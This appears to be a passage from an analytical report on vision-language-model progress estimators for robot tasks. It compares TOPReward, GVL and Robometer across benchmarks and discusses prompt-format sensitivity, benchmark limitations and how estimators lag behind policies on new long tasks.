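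With GVL, Qwen's score on Open X-Embodiment was 38% of Gemini's. With TOPReward, the same Qwen model scored 50% higher than Gemini's better result. TOPReward doesn't need the VLM to write percentages, and a model may recognise that a task is nearly finished but be bad at expressing that as a number.

This complicates comparisons between years. If one laboratory tested Qwen with GVL in 2025 and another tested it with TOPReward in 2026, VOC would quadruple without any change in the model. Qwen's average on three parts of ManiRewardBench also fell from 0.945 to 0.500 when Chen and colleagues changed only the formatting, by wrapping the TOPReward prompt in a chat template (the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply).

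The gains in ordering extend to two-armed tasks. Eleven of the 33 datasets come from ALOHA robots, with tasks such as making coffee and using a screwdriver. TOPReward with Qwen averages about 0.93 on these eleven and 0.85 on the other 22. In 2024, GVL's median on 250 ALOHA tasks was 0.12 without examples. The tasks, VLMs and query methods differ, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.93 doesn't measure a rate of improvement, but zero-shot ordering no longer appears to fail whenever a robot has two arms.

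None of this tests fine resolution. An estimator that could identify only which of three subtasks the robot was on could reach 0.94, the same as TOPReward's score on ManiRewardBench. Chen and colleagues themselves expect noisy estimates on tasks that need precise alignment or involve small objects, if the VLM can't distinguish intermediate states.

OpenGVL's *Task Completion Leaderboard* has the same limitation. It scores VLMs by VOC, both without example episodes and with two, and keeps two tasks hidden so that models can't have trained on them. Every episode in the hidden tasks is a success, so those scores don't cover failed attempts.

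### Do the gains carry over to real policy runs?

TOPReward and Robometer allow a rough check because both have published Pearson correlations on demonstrations and on successful policy runs in RRM-Bench-1K. This is fairer than comparing different kinds of VOC, although the tests still differ in their reference curves and frame sampling.

| Estimator | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench | Successful runs in RRM-Bench-1K |
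|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.856 | 0.915 | 0.379 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.840 | 0.861 | 0.832 |

TOPReward was slightly ahead of Robometer on clean demonstrations but far behind on policy runs, a drop that the demonstration results did not predict. Robometer's score hardly changed, so the newer videos can't be equally hard for every estimator. TOPReward's drop might be due to retries or to a difference in prompt formatting, since the method is sensitive to formatting.

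The two tests also give different results for whole attempts. Chen and colleagues ran their own test of success detection on 150 successes and 129 failures. TOPReward with the same VLM scored a random success above a random failure 93.9% of the time, and Robometer did so 93.0% of the time. Liang and colleagues compared final scores with how much of the task each attempt had completed. The rank correlation was 0.081 for TOPReward and 0.473 for Robometer. For success detection, TOPReward used a special score that combines several queries, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

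Developers usually choose both the tasks and the competitors in these comparisons, and their own model usually wins. Cao and colleagues selected the 50 unseen tasks, designed the ground-truth labels, and trained the competing models. Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench and selected 33 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets for quality. There are good reasons for such choices, and giving each model the same training data, as Cao and colleagues did, removes one common source of unfairness. But a method's lead in its developers' own test is weak evidence that it will lead on somebody else's robot. RRM-Bench-1K provides better evidence because its developers tested existing methods and didn't propose their own.

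### A lag on new tasks

The evidence suggests that estimators are not falling further behind policies on familiar tasks. Estimators adapted with a modest amount of labelled data can follow long assemblies, and a laboratory that practises the same assembly for months will collect many more recordings to train the estimator on.

New long tasks are harder for estimators. A policy such as GPT-6 Astra can attempt one immediately, while Grana first needs labelled recordings of it. GPT-6 can also estimate progress without labelled examples, but it was inaccurate on the eighteen-step car. So an accurate estimator for a new long task becomes available only after policies have begun attempting it. This delay would grow if policies took on new tasks faster than people could label them, and shrink if pretraining kept reducing the number of labelled recordings each task needs. The results from 2026 show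 that both are possible, but not which is happening faster.

The policies' own mistakes may help estimators keep up. Du and colleagues collected 12,844 labelled actions from GPT-6 Astra's runs and fine-tuned Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, on them to judge individual actions. Its accuracy at naming the type of failure rose from 32.58% to 74.24%. Judging whether one grasp failed is easier than placing it on a progress scale, but the labels come from the kind of run that is difficult for estimators, and a policy that attempts more tasks produces more actions to label.

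Neither VOC nor RMSE measures resolution within a subtask separately, so a gap between estimators and policies would be hardest to see there. An estimator could keep up with policies at recognising which step the robot is on but fall behind at judging whether a screw is going in, and the published scores would look much the same.
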